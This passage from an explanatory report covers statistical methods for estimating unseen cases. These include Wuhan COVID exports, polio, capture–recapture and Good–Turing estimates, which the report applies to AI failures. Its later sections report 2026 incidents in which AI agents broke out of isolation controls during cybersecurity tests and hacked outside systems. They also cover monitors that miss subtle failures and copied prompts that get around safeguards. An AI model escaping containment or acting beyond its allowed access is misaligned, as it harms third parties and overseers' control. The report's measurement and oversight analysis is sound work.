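The published estimate of 1,723 excludes the three travellers and covers people whose symptoms began by 12 January. Imai and colleagues based the 95% interval, 427 to 4,471, on the likelihood, keeping the totals that fit three exports almost as well as the best estimate does. The exact limits for three detections, 0.62 and 8.77, would give a slightly wider interval of about 360 to 5,050.

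They also varied the inputs. If the airport served only the city's 11 million people, each resident would be more likely to fly, and three exported cases would imply only 996 cases in total. A detection window of eight days raises the estimate to 2,155. With two exported cases instead of three, the estimate is 1,149. Its lower limit of 190 is still more than four times the 44 cases then known worldwide, so their conclusion that the official count missed most cases did not depend on any one of these inputs being right.

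The main assumptions affect the estimate in different directions:

- Travellers stay abroad long enough to fall ill there. If some went home first, the true number of cases was higher.
- Travellers have the same risk of infection as everyone else. Visitors to Wuhan had less time to catch the virus, which would also make the true number higher. But if people at higher risk flew more often, or if patients went abroad for treatment, it was lower.
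- Other countries find every case of comparable severity. If they found only half, the true number was about 3,450.

The estimate covers only people ill enough to need hospital care, so it leaves out mild and symptomless infections. It also leaves out infected people who had not yet developed symptoms by 12 January. If infections were doubling every week, about 40% of all infections up to that date would have occurred in the previous five days.

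Five days later the team published a second report with the same title, *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), which put the total at 4,000 by 18 January, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. According to Imperial College London's summary, other countries had by then found seven cases whose symptoms had begun by 18 January. The team warned against concluding that the outbreak had doubled in six days, because the exported cases were still few and reports of them arrived late and often without a date for the first symptoms.

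### What later estimates found

Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2021), in *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, fitted a transmission model to daily case counts from Chinese cities and other countries. They estimated 6,733 infections in Wuhan between 1 and 18 January 2020, with an interval of 3,500 to 10,914, and calculated that the authorities had detected 5% of infections. Their estimate fits Imperial College's well, since it includes mild infections, but the two are not independent because both used exported cases and assumed that other countries detected every one.

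Other models gave larger figures. *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* estimates 18,829 new infections in Wuhan between 10 and 23 January, with an interval of 3,761 to 38,808. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* reports published estimates of the city's total by late January ranging from 12,400 to 75,815. The estimate based on three travellers was right that Wuhan had thousands of infections rather than dozens, but later estimates of the number varied widely.

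Researchers agree even less about how many people were infected at the start of the outbreak. Read and colleagues estimated that 15 people in Wuhan were carrying the virus on 1 January, with an interval of 5 to 37. China's disease control agency later analysed 72,314 case records in *The Epidemiological Characteristics of an Outbreak of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Diseases (COVID-19)* (2020). These included 105 people who had caught the virus by 31 December, according to Sixth Tone's *105 People Were Infected With COVID-19 by Dec. 31, Study Says*. That is a minimum, because the agency could count only infections that were eventually recorded. Liu and colleagues' figure of about 3,400 at the time of identification is far higher. Read and colleagues' interval was probably too narrow because it allowed for chance but not for errors in the model, such as its assumption that reporting stayed consistent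 throughout January. An outbreak that starts small and grows fast can produce much the same case counts as one that starts larger and grows more slowly.

### Travellers with resistant gonorrhoea

Imported cases can give early warning of drug resistance too. In England, the UK Health Security Agency counted 13 cases of gonorrhoea resistant to ceftriaxone, the main treatment, in 2024 and 14 in the first five months of 2025. It linked most of them to travel to or from the Asia-Pacific region. The monthly rate was therefore about 2.6 times as high in 2025, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 5.5 if the cases were independent. The interval should be wider if some patients infected each other.

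The increase could have come from more resistance abroad, more travel, more spread within England or more testing. Laboratories usually need to grow the bacteria to test for resistance, but most diagnoses rely on molecular tests that do not require growing them. If clinics diagnosed half of resistant infections and laboratories grew bacteria from a third of those (both invented figures), the 14 cases would represent about 84 infections. To estimate how common resistance was in the countries travellers visited, investigators would also need to know how many travellers caught gonorrhoea there, resistant or not.

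### One visible case among many silent ones

Some infections cause a recognisable illness in a known share of the people who catch them. Most people who catch poliovirus, for example, never become paralysed. In June 2022 an unvaccinated young adult from Rockland County, New York, developed leg weakness, and laboratories identified type 2 poliovirus descended from the live virus in an oral vaccine. *Public Health Response to a Case of Paralytic Poliomyelitis* (Link-Gelles, Lutterloh and colleagues, 2022) gives an expected ratio of one case of paralysis per about 1,900 type 2 infections in unvaccinated people.

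One case therefore suggests about 1,900 infections. Because only one person was paralysed, the 95% interval runs from about 50 to 10,600, even if the ratio is exactly right. Infections among vaccinated people would add to this total, because the inactivated vaccine used in the United States prevents paralysis but not infection of the gut. Vaccinated people can also still spread the virus.

The 1,900 infections need not all have been near the patient. Suppose travellers had started 20 separate chains of transmission around the country, each with 100 infections among unvaccinated people. Each chain would have a 5% chance of paralysing someone, but together they would be expected to produce about one case. Doctors would then find a patient in one community while the other 19 chains went unnoticed. A single paralysed patient is therefore evidence about the total number of infections everywhere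 doctors would have recognised the illness.

Wastewater can show whether there was sustained spread near a detected case. *Wastewater Testing and Detection of Poliovirus Type 2* (Ryerson, Lang and colleagues, 2022) reports type 2 poliovirus in 89 of 1,076 samples (8.3%), from ten of 48 sewer networks in and around New York City. Doctors had found only one patient with symptoms, but most of the viruses in the wastewater were genetically linked to that patient's, and one sample predated the symptoms by 25 days. Ryerson and colleagues concluded that the virus had been spreading in at least five counties.

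Ryerson and colleagues say that the tests cannot show how many people were infected. They did not count one positive sample from Nassau County as evidence of spread there, because an isolated detection may come from someone who was only visiting or working in the county.

Because no second paralysed patient was found, the rule of three also gives an upper bound of 3 × 1,900, or about 5,700, further infections among unvaccinated people. This bound assumes that doctors would have recognised every case of paralysis, and it does not cover infections too recent to have caused paralysis.

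### Genetic distance and cases without a link

Viruses accumulate mutations as they spread, so the number of differences between two samples indicates how long ago they had a common ancestor. If a lineage gains μ mutations a year, two samples taken at the same time that differ by m mutations had a common ancestor about m/(2μ) years earlier, because both lineages have been mutating. When one sample is itself the ancestor, as with a vaccine strain, the time is about m/μ.

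The New York patient's virus differed from the vaccine strain by ten mutations in the gene for VP1, one of the proteins in its shell. Link-Gelles and colleagues say this suggests up to a year of transmission in an unknown location. If ten mutations a year is typical, chance alone means transmission could have lasted from about six months to nearly two years. The virus had therefore probably infected a long series of people before it paralysed this patient, though many of them may have lived abroad.

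Researchers can easily draw too precise a conclusion from genetic evidence. In January 2020, a traveller from Wuhan became the first confirmed COVID-19 patient in the United States, in Washington State. Almost six weeks later, a teenager in the same county who had not travelled abroad tested positive. The teenager's virus had the same mutations as the traveller's, plus a few more. Trevor Bedford, a geneticist in Seattle, concluded that the virus had probably been spreading unnoticed since the traveller arrived, and that hundreds of people might already have caught it.

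The virus had been spreading unnoticed, but later studies with many more genomes found that the outbreak more likely began with another traveller, up to several weeks later. The virus gains only about two mutations a month, so most people pass it on unchanged, and two travellers infected in the same place can carry nearly identical viruses. The teenager's lack of foreign travel was good evidence of local spread, but the genetic similarity was much weaker evidence of who had started it.

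In August 2023 the first six known infections with BA.2.86, a new variant of the same virus, came from Israel, Denmark, the United States and Britain. The variant had more than 30 changes in its spike protein compared with BA.2, its closest known relative, so it had been evolving unobserved for a long time. The six viruses closely resembled one another, and the British patient had not travelled recently. This suggested that the variant had recently begun to spread between countries.

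If each infection had a 1% chance of being sequenced (an invented figure), six detections would imply about 600 infections, with a 95% interval of 220 to 1,300. But countries differ greatly in how much they sequence, and the first detections of a new variant tend to come from those that sequence the most. If most infections were in countries that sequence less, 600 would be far too low. A descendant of BA.2.86 became dominant worldwide within months, but many other variants found in several countries soon disappear.

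### Sampling every week for a growing variant

A surveillance programme can also look for a new variant by sequencing some samples every week. The chance of missing it is the product of the chances of missing it on each day. While the variant is rare, the programme has a 95% chance of at least one detection when

samples per day × sum of the daily prevalences ≈ 3

This applies the rule of three to prevalence summed over time. Wohl and colleagues use the same reasoning for a variant that starts as one of 10,000 infections and grows 10% a day. It passes 1% on day 47, by which point the daily prevalences add up to about 0.108. Dividing 3 by 0.108 gives 28 sequences a day, or 196 a week.

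Detecting the variant within 30 days would take 158 sequences a day, or 1,106 a week. Its prevalence would be only 0.2% on day 30, so the programme would need more than five times as many sequences to detect it 17 days earlier. A variant that produces more virus, like the one described earlier, has a higher coefficient of detection, so 147 sequences a week are enough to detect it before it passes 1% prevalence.

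The result also depends on how common the variant is at the start. *Estimating the probability of detecting a variant*, phylosamp's guide to periodic sampling, considers the same kind of variant but starts with three infections in 10,000. With 20 samples a day, 16 of them readable, the chance of detection is 71% within 30 days and 90% by the time the variant reaches 1%.

Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, give a simple formula for the prevalence at the first detection. With 95% probability, it is no higher than

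3 × r × e^(rL) / (n × sensitivity)

where r is the growth rate per day, n is the number of samples per day and L is the number of days before a test can pick up a new infection. For a growth rate of 0.1, 28 samples a day and a perfect test with no lag, this gives 1.1%, close to the 1% that Wohl and colleagues aimed for. A variant that grows twice as fast requires twice as many samples. A lag of ten days raises the requirement by a factor of 2.7.

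The prevalence at the first detection follows an exponential distribution, so it varies widely. In this example the average is 0.36%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.01% to 1.3%. The variant also keeps spreading while the laboratory processes the sample. If results take two weeks, a variant at 1% when the sample was taken will be at about 4% when the programme receives the result.

A test that detects infection earlier is not always worth its price. Mastin and colleagues studied *Phytophthora ramorum*, which infects rhododendrons and larches in Britain. Inspectors can see the disease after about 14 days, while a rapid test detects it after three. The test raises the cost of checking a plant from £10 to £16 and detects 53% of infected plants, compared with 65% for good inspectors. Because the disease spreads slowly, the 11 days gained would change its prevalence by only about 4%. Surveillance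 with the rapid test would therefore cost 1.9 times as much for the same result. The test would be worth using only if the disease doubled in about 12 days or less.

Once a programme has found a variant, it can combine several weeks of data to track its prevalence. Wohl and colleagues give the latest week full weight and the three weeks before it weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The programme then needs 167 sequences a week to measure a prevalence of 10% to within a quarter of its value, whereas a single survey would need 554. But old data bias the estimate when prevalence is changing fast. If the variant is growing at 10% a day and has just reached 10%, the weighted average will be only about 6%, which misses the true value by more than a quarter.

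### What carries over to AI models

Failures of a deployed AI model do not usually spread from user to user. A developer typically releases a model to many people at once, so a failure it is prone to can occur from the first day. Suppose there are ten such failures a day, and the developer has a 1% chance of noticing each one. The first detection will come after about 100 failures, around day 10. If the report takes another 14 days, there will have been about 240 failures by then, compared with 400 if the total had doubled every week after detection, as in an outbreak. A disclosure delay therefore adds failures roughly in proportion to its length.

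Growth in usage raises the number of failures without changing the failure rate. If usage doubles every 60 days, daily failures will rise about 18% in two weeks. A developer who sees reports increasing should divide them by the number of conversations before concluding that the model has become worse. The rate can still change suddenly for everyone, for instance when the developer updates the model or a widely used tool breaks.

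A failure can spread like an epidemic when people or agents pass on its cause. Users may copy a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, or agents may reuse what earlier agents left online, as they did in AISI's test. The formula for a growing variant then applies, and the developer needs to estimate the growth rate to use it. If use of a prompt grows by 10% a day, the developer would have to check about 3,000 random conversations every day with a perfect grader to have a 95% chance of catching it before it reaches one conversation in 10,000. If the failure rate were constant at one in 10,000, checking about 30,000 conversations in total, over any period, would give the same chance.

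The method used for Wuhan also works for AI failures if an outside group sees a known share of a model's conversations. If a company handles 0.1% of all conversations and finds three failures, the total is probably around 3,000, with a 95% interval of about 600 to 8,800. As with air travellers, the estimate is valid only if the company's conversations resemble the rest and the company finds all the failures in them.

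Similar failures in unrelated accounts are weaker evidence of spread than similar viruses in unrelated patients. Everyone uses the same model, so many users can run into the same failure independently. Investigators would need a more specific sign of copying, such as a long and unusual prompt that appears word for word in several accounts.

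## Estimating the cases and kinds of failure nobody has reported

If two systems search for the same failures independently, the overlap between their findings indicates how many failures both missed. Ecologists developed this method, capture–recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

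### Two detection systems

Suppose an automated monitor finds 12 failures in a month of conversations and users report 9, with 3 failures on both lists. The monitor found 3 of the 9 failures that users reported, or a third. If it also found a third of all failures, there were 36.

More generally, let N be the true number of failures, and suppose the two systems detect each failure with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The expected counts are N × p₁ and N × p₂, and if the systems are independent, N × p₁ × p₂ failures will be on both lists. Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third cancels both probabilities:

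N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases each system found, and m is the number of cases both found. The estimate uses only these counts, so investigators do not need to know either system's detection probability in advance.

| | Users reported it | Users did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor found it | 3 | 9 |
| Monitor missed it | 6 | unknown |

The unknown number is 9 × 6 / 3, or 18. Together with the 18 different failures on the two lists, that makes 36.

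With small counts, this estimate tends to be too high, because an overlap that happens to be close to zero makes it enormous. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a study of cases in southern Belgium in 2012, therefore uses a correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

For the AI failures this gives 13 × 10/4 − 1, or about 31. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a 95% interval to go with it:

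N ± 1.96 × √[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))]

The result is 13 to 50, but the lower limit is impossible because investigators already know of 18 failures. An exact calculation, which finds the totals that could plausibly produce an overlap of three, gives 20 to about 150. With only three matches, investigators can conclude little more than that they probably missed some failures.

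Errors in the lists can also inflate the estimate. If investigators don't realise that one user report and one monitor alert concern the same conversation, the overlap drops to two and the simple estimate rises from 36 to 54. If four of the monitor's finds are false alarms that no user reported, removing them lowers the estimate from 36 to 8 × 9/3, or 24.

Health agencies use the method to check their own surveillance. For example, they look for acute flaccid paralysis in children, a sudden limb weakness that can be a sign of polio. It has other causes too, so even a region without polio should find some cases, and the World Health Organization's target is at least 1 per 100,000 children under 15 each year. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* compares two sources in Italy's Marche region. Routine surveillance by phone found 0.54 cases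 per 100,000, and hospital discharge records contained 2.72. The capture–recapture estimate was 3.84, well above the target, so the region had fallen short because its phone surveillance missed most cases.

By these figures, phone surveillance found 14% of cases, hospital records found 71%, and about a quarter were in neither source. The paper gives 85.85% for hospital records, which does not match its own rates. That figure may be an error, since it is exactly 100% minus the 14.15% for phone surveillance.

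### When both systems notice the same obvious cases

Some failures are easier to notice than others. A monitor and a user will both tend to spot an obvious one, and both will tend to miss a subtle one. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 110 failures, of which 10 are obvious and 100 are subtle:

| | True failures | Monitor finds | Users report | On both lists |
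|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Subtle | 100 | 6 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Total | 110 | 12 | 9 | 3.24 |

The monitor and the users detect failures independently within each group, but the totals are almost the same as in the first example. The formula gives about 33 failures when there are 110. In general, the estimate is roughly N/(1 + c), where c is the covariance of the two detection probabilities across failures, divided by the product of their averages. Here c is about 2.3.

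When one system finds everything the other does, the formula gives an estimate of zero cases missed by both. For example, IT Brief UK reports OpenAI's claim that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. The estimate would be zero here, but the monitor and the employees may have overlooked the same subtle cases.

One detection system can also make another less likely to record the same failure. If the monitor stops a conversation as soon as it detects a failure, the user has less reason to report it. Fewer failures then appear in both the monitor's detections and the user reports, which makes the estimate too high.

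Because positive dependence is so common, *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* also uses a formula by the statistician Anne Chao that is less sensitive to it. For two systems, the formula estimates the number of missed cases as the square of the number found by only one system, divided by four times the number found by both. In the first example that is 15²/12, or 18.75, which is close to 18. The formula would not have revealed that both systems missed 92 of the 110 failures.

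### What a third source adds

A third source lets investigators test whether the other two are independent. Suppose staff also audit the conversations and find half of the obvious failures and 5% of the subtle ones. Among the failures the audit found, investigators can count those that both the monitor and the users missed. In the example, the odds that users reported a failure the audit found are about four times as high if the monitor found it too. If the monitor and user reports were independent, the odds would be the same either way.

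Investigators can then correct for the dependence:

missed by all three = (found by all three × A₁ × A₂ × A₃) / (B₁₂ × B₁₃ × B₂₃)

Each A is the number of failures that one system alone found, and each B is the number that exactly two systems found. With the expected counts for the 110 failures, the formula gives about 72 missed failures and a total of 96, much closer to the truth than 33. The total is still too low because the formula assumes that the monitor and the users are just as strongly linked among failures the audit missed as among those it found.

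But the correction needs far more data than the example contains. Only one or two failures would be on all three lists, and the estimate of missed cases is proportional to that number, so one failure more or fewer could double or halve the estimate.

*Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, a review of methods, notes that at least three sources are preferable because two may be correlated. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* uses at least three and tests for dependence before making its main estimate. Its sources were hard to compare, though, because one covered only part of the country for seven months a year. However many sources are used, capture–recapture can't count cases that none of them could have detected, such as people who never see a doctor or failures that neither monitors nor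 people can recognise.

### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

Capture–recapture estimates the number of cases of a known kind of failure. Investigators may also want to know how many kinds they have never seen. Suppose a developer collects 60 failures at random and sorts them into 9 kinds. Three kinds account for 52 of the failures, two kinds appear twice each, and four appear once each.

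To estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, the Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, by the total number of failures, n. Here the estimate is 4/60, or about 7%. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) traces the formula to Alan Turing's work on breaking the Enigma code. Turing's colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

There is a simple way to see why it works. Imagine that the developer collects one more failure, making 61. The last one is of a new kind exactly when its kind appears only once among the 61. Any of the 61 could equally well have come last, so the chance is the expected share of failures whose kind appears once. In symbols, as *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, sets out,

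E[f₁ after n + 1 draws]/(n + 1) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

where pᵢ is the share of failures that belong to kind i. The right-hand side is the chance that the next draw is of a kind missing from the first n. The developer has 60 failures rather than 61, but this makes little difference.

With only four kinds seen once, the 7% estimate is imprecise. A common approximation for its standard error is √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. This gives 4.6 percentage points, so the true chance could be from close to zero to about 16%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution of kinds. It needs about 10,300 failures to ensure an error below five percentage points at 95% confidence, and with 60 failures it is too loose to be useful.

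A developer may also worry about kinds of failure that it has seen too rarely to understand. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to situations that a machine-learning system for sensors has encountered fewer than some minimum number of times. For the 60 failures, the chance that the next one belongs to a kind seen exactly once is about 2f₂/n, another 7%. The chance that it belongs to a kind seen at most once is therefore about 13%.

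### How many kinds remain unseen

Chao's lower bound uses the same counts to estimate the total number of kinds:

kinds in total ≥ kinds seen + f₁²/(2f₂)

For the 60 failures this is 9 + 16/4, or 13. A version for small samples replaces the last term with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which gives 11.

To derive the bound, suppose kind i is expected to appear λᵢ times and follows a Poisson distribution. The expected number of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then the sums of e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum cannot exceed twice the product of the other two. Rearranging gives

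E[f₀] ≥ E[f₁]² / (2 × E[f₂])

where f₀ is the number of unseen kinds. The two sides are equal only if all kinds are equally common.

The bound can be far too low when many kinds are very rare. Suppose there are another 1,000 kinds, each making up one in a million failures. Together they account for 0.1% of failures, so 60 failures would probably include none of them. The bound would still be about 13, although the true number is over 1,000. The developer may care more about the 7% chance that the next failure is a new kind than about the number of kinds, unless the rare kinds are especially harmful.

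Treating the unseen share of probability as the unseen share of kinds usually underestimates the number of kinds. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) samples a language model's answers to a question, groups them by meaning and estimates how many different meanings the model could produce. One estimator it discusses divides the number of kinds seen by 1 − f₁/n. For the 60 failures this gives 9.6 kinds, because it treats the missing 7% of probability as 7% of kinds. Unseen kinds are usually rarer than those already seen, so they make up a larger share of kinds than of failures. The paper proposes a hybrid estimator to overcome the weaknesses of the existing ones.

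The estimates also depend on how finely reviewers sort failures. If they split the three common kinds into many narrow ones, more kinds will appear only once and the chance of a new kind will rise, although the failures are the same. Reviewers should settle on their categories before they count.

### Software testing as species discovery

Software engineers use these estimates to judge when testing has stopped being productive. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it misbehaves. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as a problem of species discovery, in which each input is a sample and a species might be a part of the program's code that the input causes to run. The share of inputs that revealed a species no other input has revealed estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new one.

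One input can belong to several species, just as one conversation can contain several kinds of failure. For such data, Chao suggested to Böhme recording which species appear in each input, rather than treating each input as one individual. Dividing the number of species seen in exactly one input by the number of inputs then gives the expected number of new species in the next input, which can exceed one.

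Biologists' formulas can also predict how many new species further tests will find. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this use. With f₀ unseen kinds, the expected number of new ones in m more samples is

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(n × f₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

Given Chao's estimate of 4 unseen kinds (f₀) for the 60 failures, another 60 failures should reveal about 2.5 new kinds. If that is roughly right, the developer will find about one new kind for every 24 failures in the second batch.

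*Assurances in Software Testing* also points out that if a fuzzer has found no errors, any error would be a new species. The estimated chance of discovering a new species is therefore an upper bound on the chance of an error. This bound is often weak. Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million random inputs without an error and has seen 50 species exactly once each. Good–Turing gives an upper bound of 50 errors per million inputs, while the rule of three gives 3 per million with 95% confidence. And if no species has appeared exactly once, Good–Turing gives zero, which is not a safe upper bound. The method is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing than for showing that a program is reliable.

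### Searches that adapt to what they find

All these formulas assume that every sample comes from the same distribution. Many fuzzers violate this assumption by design. When an input reaches new code, they keep it and try variations of it, which makes later inputs more likely to reach the same part of the program. Böhme notes that this can cause sudden surges in discoveries. A fuzzer may find nothing for hours, driving the estimated chance of discovery close to zero. It may then get past one obstacle and discover dozens of new species.

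People who look for AI failures behave in much the same way. Suppose the developer searches for more examples of the four kinds of failure that have appeared once and finds three more of each, raising the total from 60 failures to 72. No kind has now appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate falls from 7% to zero and Chao's bound falls from 13 kinds to 9. Yet nobody has searched for any other kinds, and the chance that the next random failure will be of a new kind has not changed. The developer should calculate both estimates from the original 60 failures and keep the follow-up results separate.

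A search that follows a fixed rule can also miss whole kinds of failure. OpenAI uses AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, check whether the chatbot's behaviour caused it, and group the results by theme. This can reveal problems that no user has reported, but it will rarely find failures that users enjoy, such as flattery. Any Good–Turing estimate from the results would therefore cover only the kinds of failure that tend to upset people.

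### Recent uses on language models

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the Good–Turing estimate to facts in training data. The share of facts that appear only once indicates how much a model has never seen, and the paper uses this to explain why models make up answers about obscure facts.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many items, such as theorems, a language model has not yet named but could name if asked often enough. It extrapolates from a sample of about 100,000 to one roughly 100 times as large. The simplest formula becomes very unstable beyond about twice the original sample, so the paper uses a smoothed version. The result is more speculative than an estimate of the chance that the next answer is new, because it depends on how many items are too rare to have appeared yet.

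*Forking* tests the method against data by estimating how often a context from a model's training data will be followed, in other text, by a continuation that never followed it in training. The estimates correctly track how new continuations become rarer as the context becomes more common, but they are too low overall. A developer's estimate of new kinds of failure could also be too low if it is based on one month's conversations and applied to the next month, because users start doing new things.

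None of these papers counts kinds of misbehaviour. The mathematics would be the same, but the data are harder to get. A developer can easily sample a million answers, but collecting 60 failures at random may take millions of conversations and a grader that can recognise kinds of failure nobody has described.

### Reports without a denominator

Drug regulators have long worked with reports that don't come from a defined sample. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, for example through Britain's Yellow Card scheme. Suppose a regulator receives 30 reports of liver damage. If doctors and patients report one case in 20, there were about 600 cases, but if they report half, there were about 60. To turn either number into a risk, the regulator would also need to know how many people took the drug. Some of the patients may have fallen ill for reasons unrelated to the drug.

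Changes in reporting can look like changes in risk. If a newspaper story raises the share of cases that doctors report from one in 20 to one in five, 30 reports become 120 even if no more people fell ill.

Regulators can find drugs that deserve investigation by comparing the share of each drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share for other drugs. If 20 of a drug's 400 reports mention liver damage (5%), compared with 1% of reports for other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio is 5. Differences between drugs in how readily people report side effects cancel out if they apply equally to all side effects. But the ratio also depends on how often people report the drug's other side effects, so it doesn't measure risk. If doctors stopped reporting the drug's familiar headaches and its total fell to 200 reports, the ratio would rise to 10 with the same 20 reports of liver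 damage.

The publicly disclosed AI agent incidents of 2026 have the same limitations. They became a major topic after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The table shows when some of them occurred and when the developer discovered and disclosed them.

| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
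| Anthropic, early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, automated grader | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates of the first three Anthropic incidents and of OpenAI's first disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine gives the disclosure date of the fourth Anthropic incident. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack and its discovery, and Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) gives those of OpenAI's other two incidents. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames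 ‘Error’* reports that Google and Meta also disclosed hacking incidents, but gives no dates for them. Irregular, a security company, oversaw the tests that led to these incidents and to Anthropic's four. Its chief executive blamed an error in setting up the isolation controls. Incidents at several developers may therefore share a cause, so they are not independent evidence of how often such controls fail.

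Most of the delay in making Anthropic's fourth incident public came before it was discovered. It went unnoticed for at least six months, then became public within about six weeks of discovery. Outsiders did not necessarily notice incidents sooner. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its first three incidents had detected the activity.

### What searches of old records added

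Anthropic began its first review, of about 141,000 transcripts, only after OpenAI's disclosure. That review found three incidents involving six runs, four of them against the same organisation. Anthropic came across a fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A later search scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents.

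Capture–recapture gives an estimate of four incidents, the same number already found, but it cannot rule out others. The original review found three incidents and the wider search found four, including those three, so the estimate is 3 × 4/3, or 4. With numbers this small, even two independent searches would be compatible with a total of up to eight at 95% confidence. These searches were not independent, because both relied on AI models to read transcripts and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began the second search. Both could have missed an incident that left no obvious sign of internet access.

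NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Discovers More AI Agent Containment Breaches During Hacking Probe* reports that OpenAI also found further cases when it extended its review of the Hugging Face incident to historical logs. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, included six reports. A month later, Forlini counted 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page. Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI had learned of them or disclosed them only months later. The count therefore rose from six to 19 because OpenAI searched for incidents and published them, not because 13 new ones occurred in a month.

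Accounts differ even on the date of the earliest incident. OpenAI said its first six reports covered behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* dates the earliest of them to October, and Forlini dates the earliest of the 19 to January. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing when an incident happened with when somebody noticed it, which would distort any chart of incidents by month.

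### Why the disclosures do not show a trend

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a longer list of incidents, kept by the security company Manifold Security. By 30 October, the list had 59 publicly reported incidents, which took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

This figure is probably too low, because the list can include only incidents that are already public. An incident from September can appear in an October list only if it was disclosed quickly. For the same reason, the short delay for OpenAI's incident of 6 October is weak evidence that the company now discloses incidents faster. Other incidents from that week may not become public until the following year.

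Reporting delays also make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose ten incidents happen every month and half become public within 70 days. At any time, fewer than half of the incidents from the past two months will be public, so incidents will always seem to be declining. If delays follow a stable, known distribution, analysts can correct for this by dividing each month's count by the share of incidents that should be public by now. Four known incidents from 70 days ago would suggest eight in total. But this correction misses incidents that never become public. The delays also changed in 2026 as developers searched old logs and adopted new reporting rules.

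*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices that designers of a reporting system have to make, including which incidents to count, whether to count near misses, whether to make reporting compulsory and whether to allow anonymous reports. Changing any of these can change the number of reports even if AI systems behave exactly as before.

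Whether a failure gets reported can depend on how it is classified. OpenAI knew that its agents had been posting on a wiki but had not reported it publicly. According to SiliconANGLE, the company saw the activity as another instance of misbehaviour it had already documented, and the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that a European code sets reporting deadlines of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm. But the wiki case does not clearly fit either category, and reports under the code go to authorities rather than to the public. The deadlines also start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so they would not have shortened the months before Anthropic found its fourth incident.

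OpenAI's new process sets a target of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. The company has also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic, which should raise the share of incidents it detects. More reports after September could therefore mean that the agents misbehave more, that OpenAI detects a larger share of incidents, or that it publishes more of what it detects.

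The number of incidents also depends heavily on what counts as one. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Manifold's list had 59. The larger figure presumably includes many alerts that will turn out to be minor or false, so neither number can be used to correct the other.

The disclosures establish that certain failures can happen, and they give a minimum count once analysts have removed duplicates. Estimating a rate would also require the number of comparable runs that investigators searched, including those without an incident. To measure a trend, a developer could apply the same search to a random sample of stored transcripts from each month. Suppose it finds four incidents in a million transcripts from March and nine in a million from September. The observed rate would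 have more than doubled, but the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.6 to 10, so the comparison could not show whether incidents had become more common.

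## Measuring AI failure rates on real conversations

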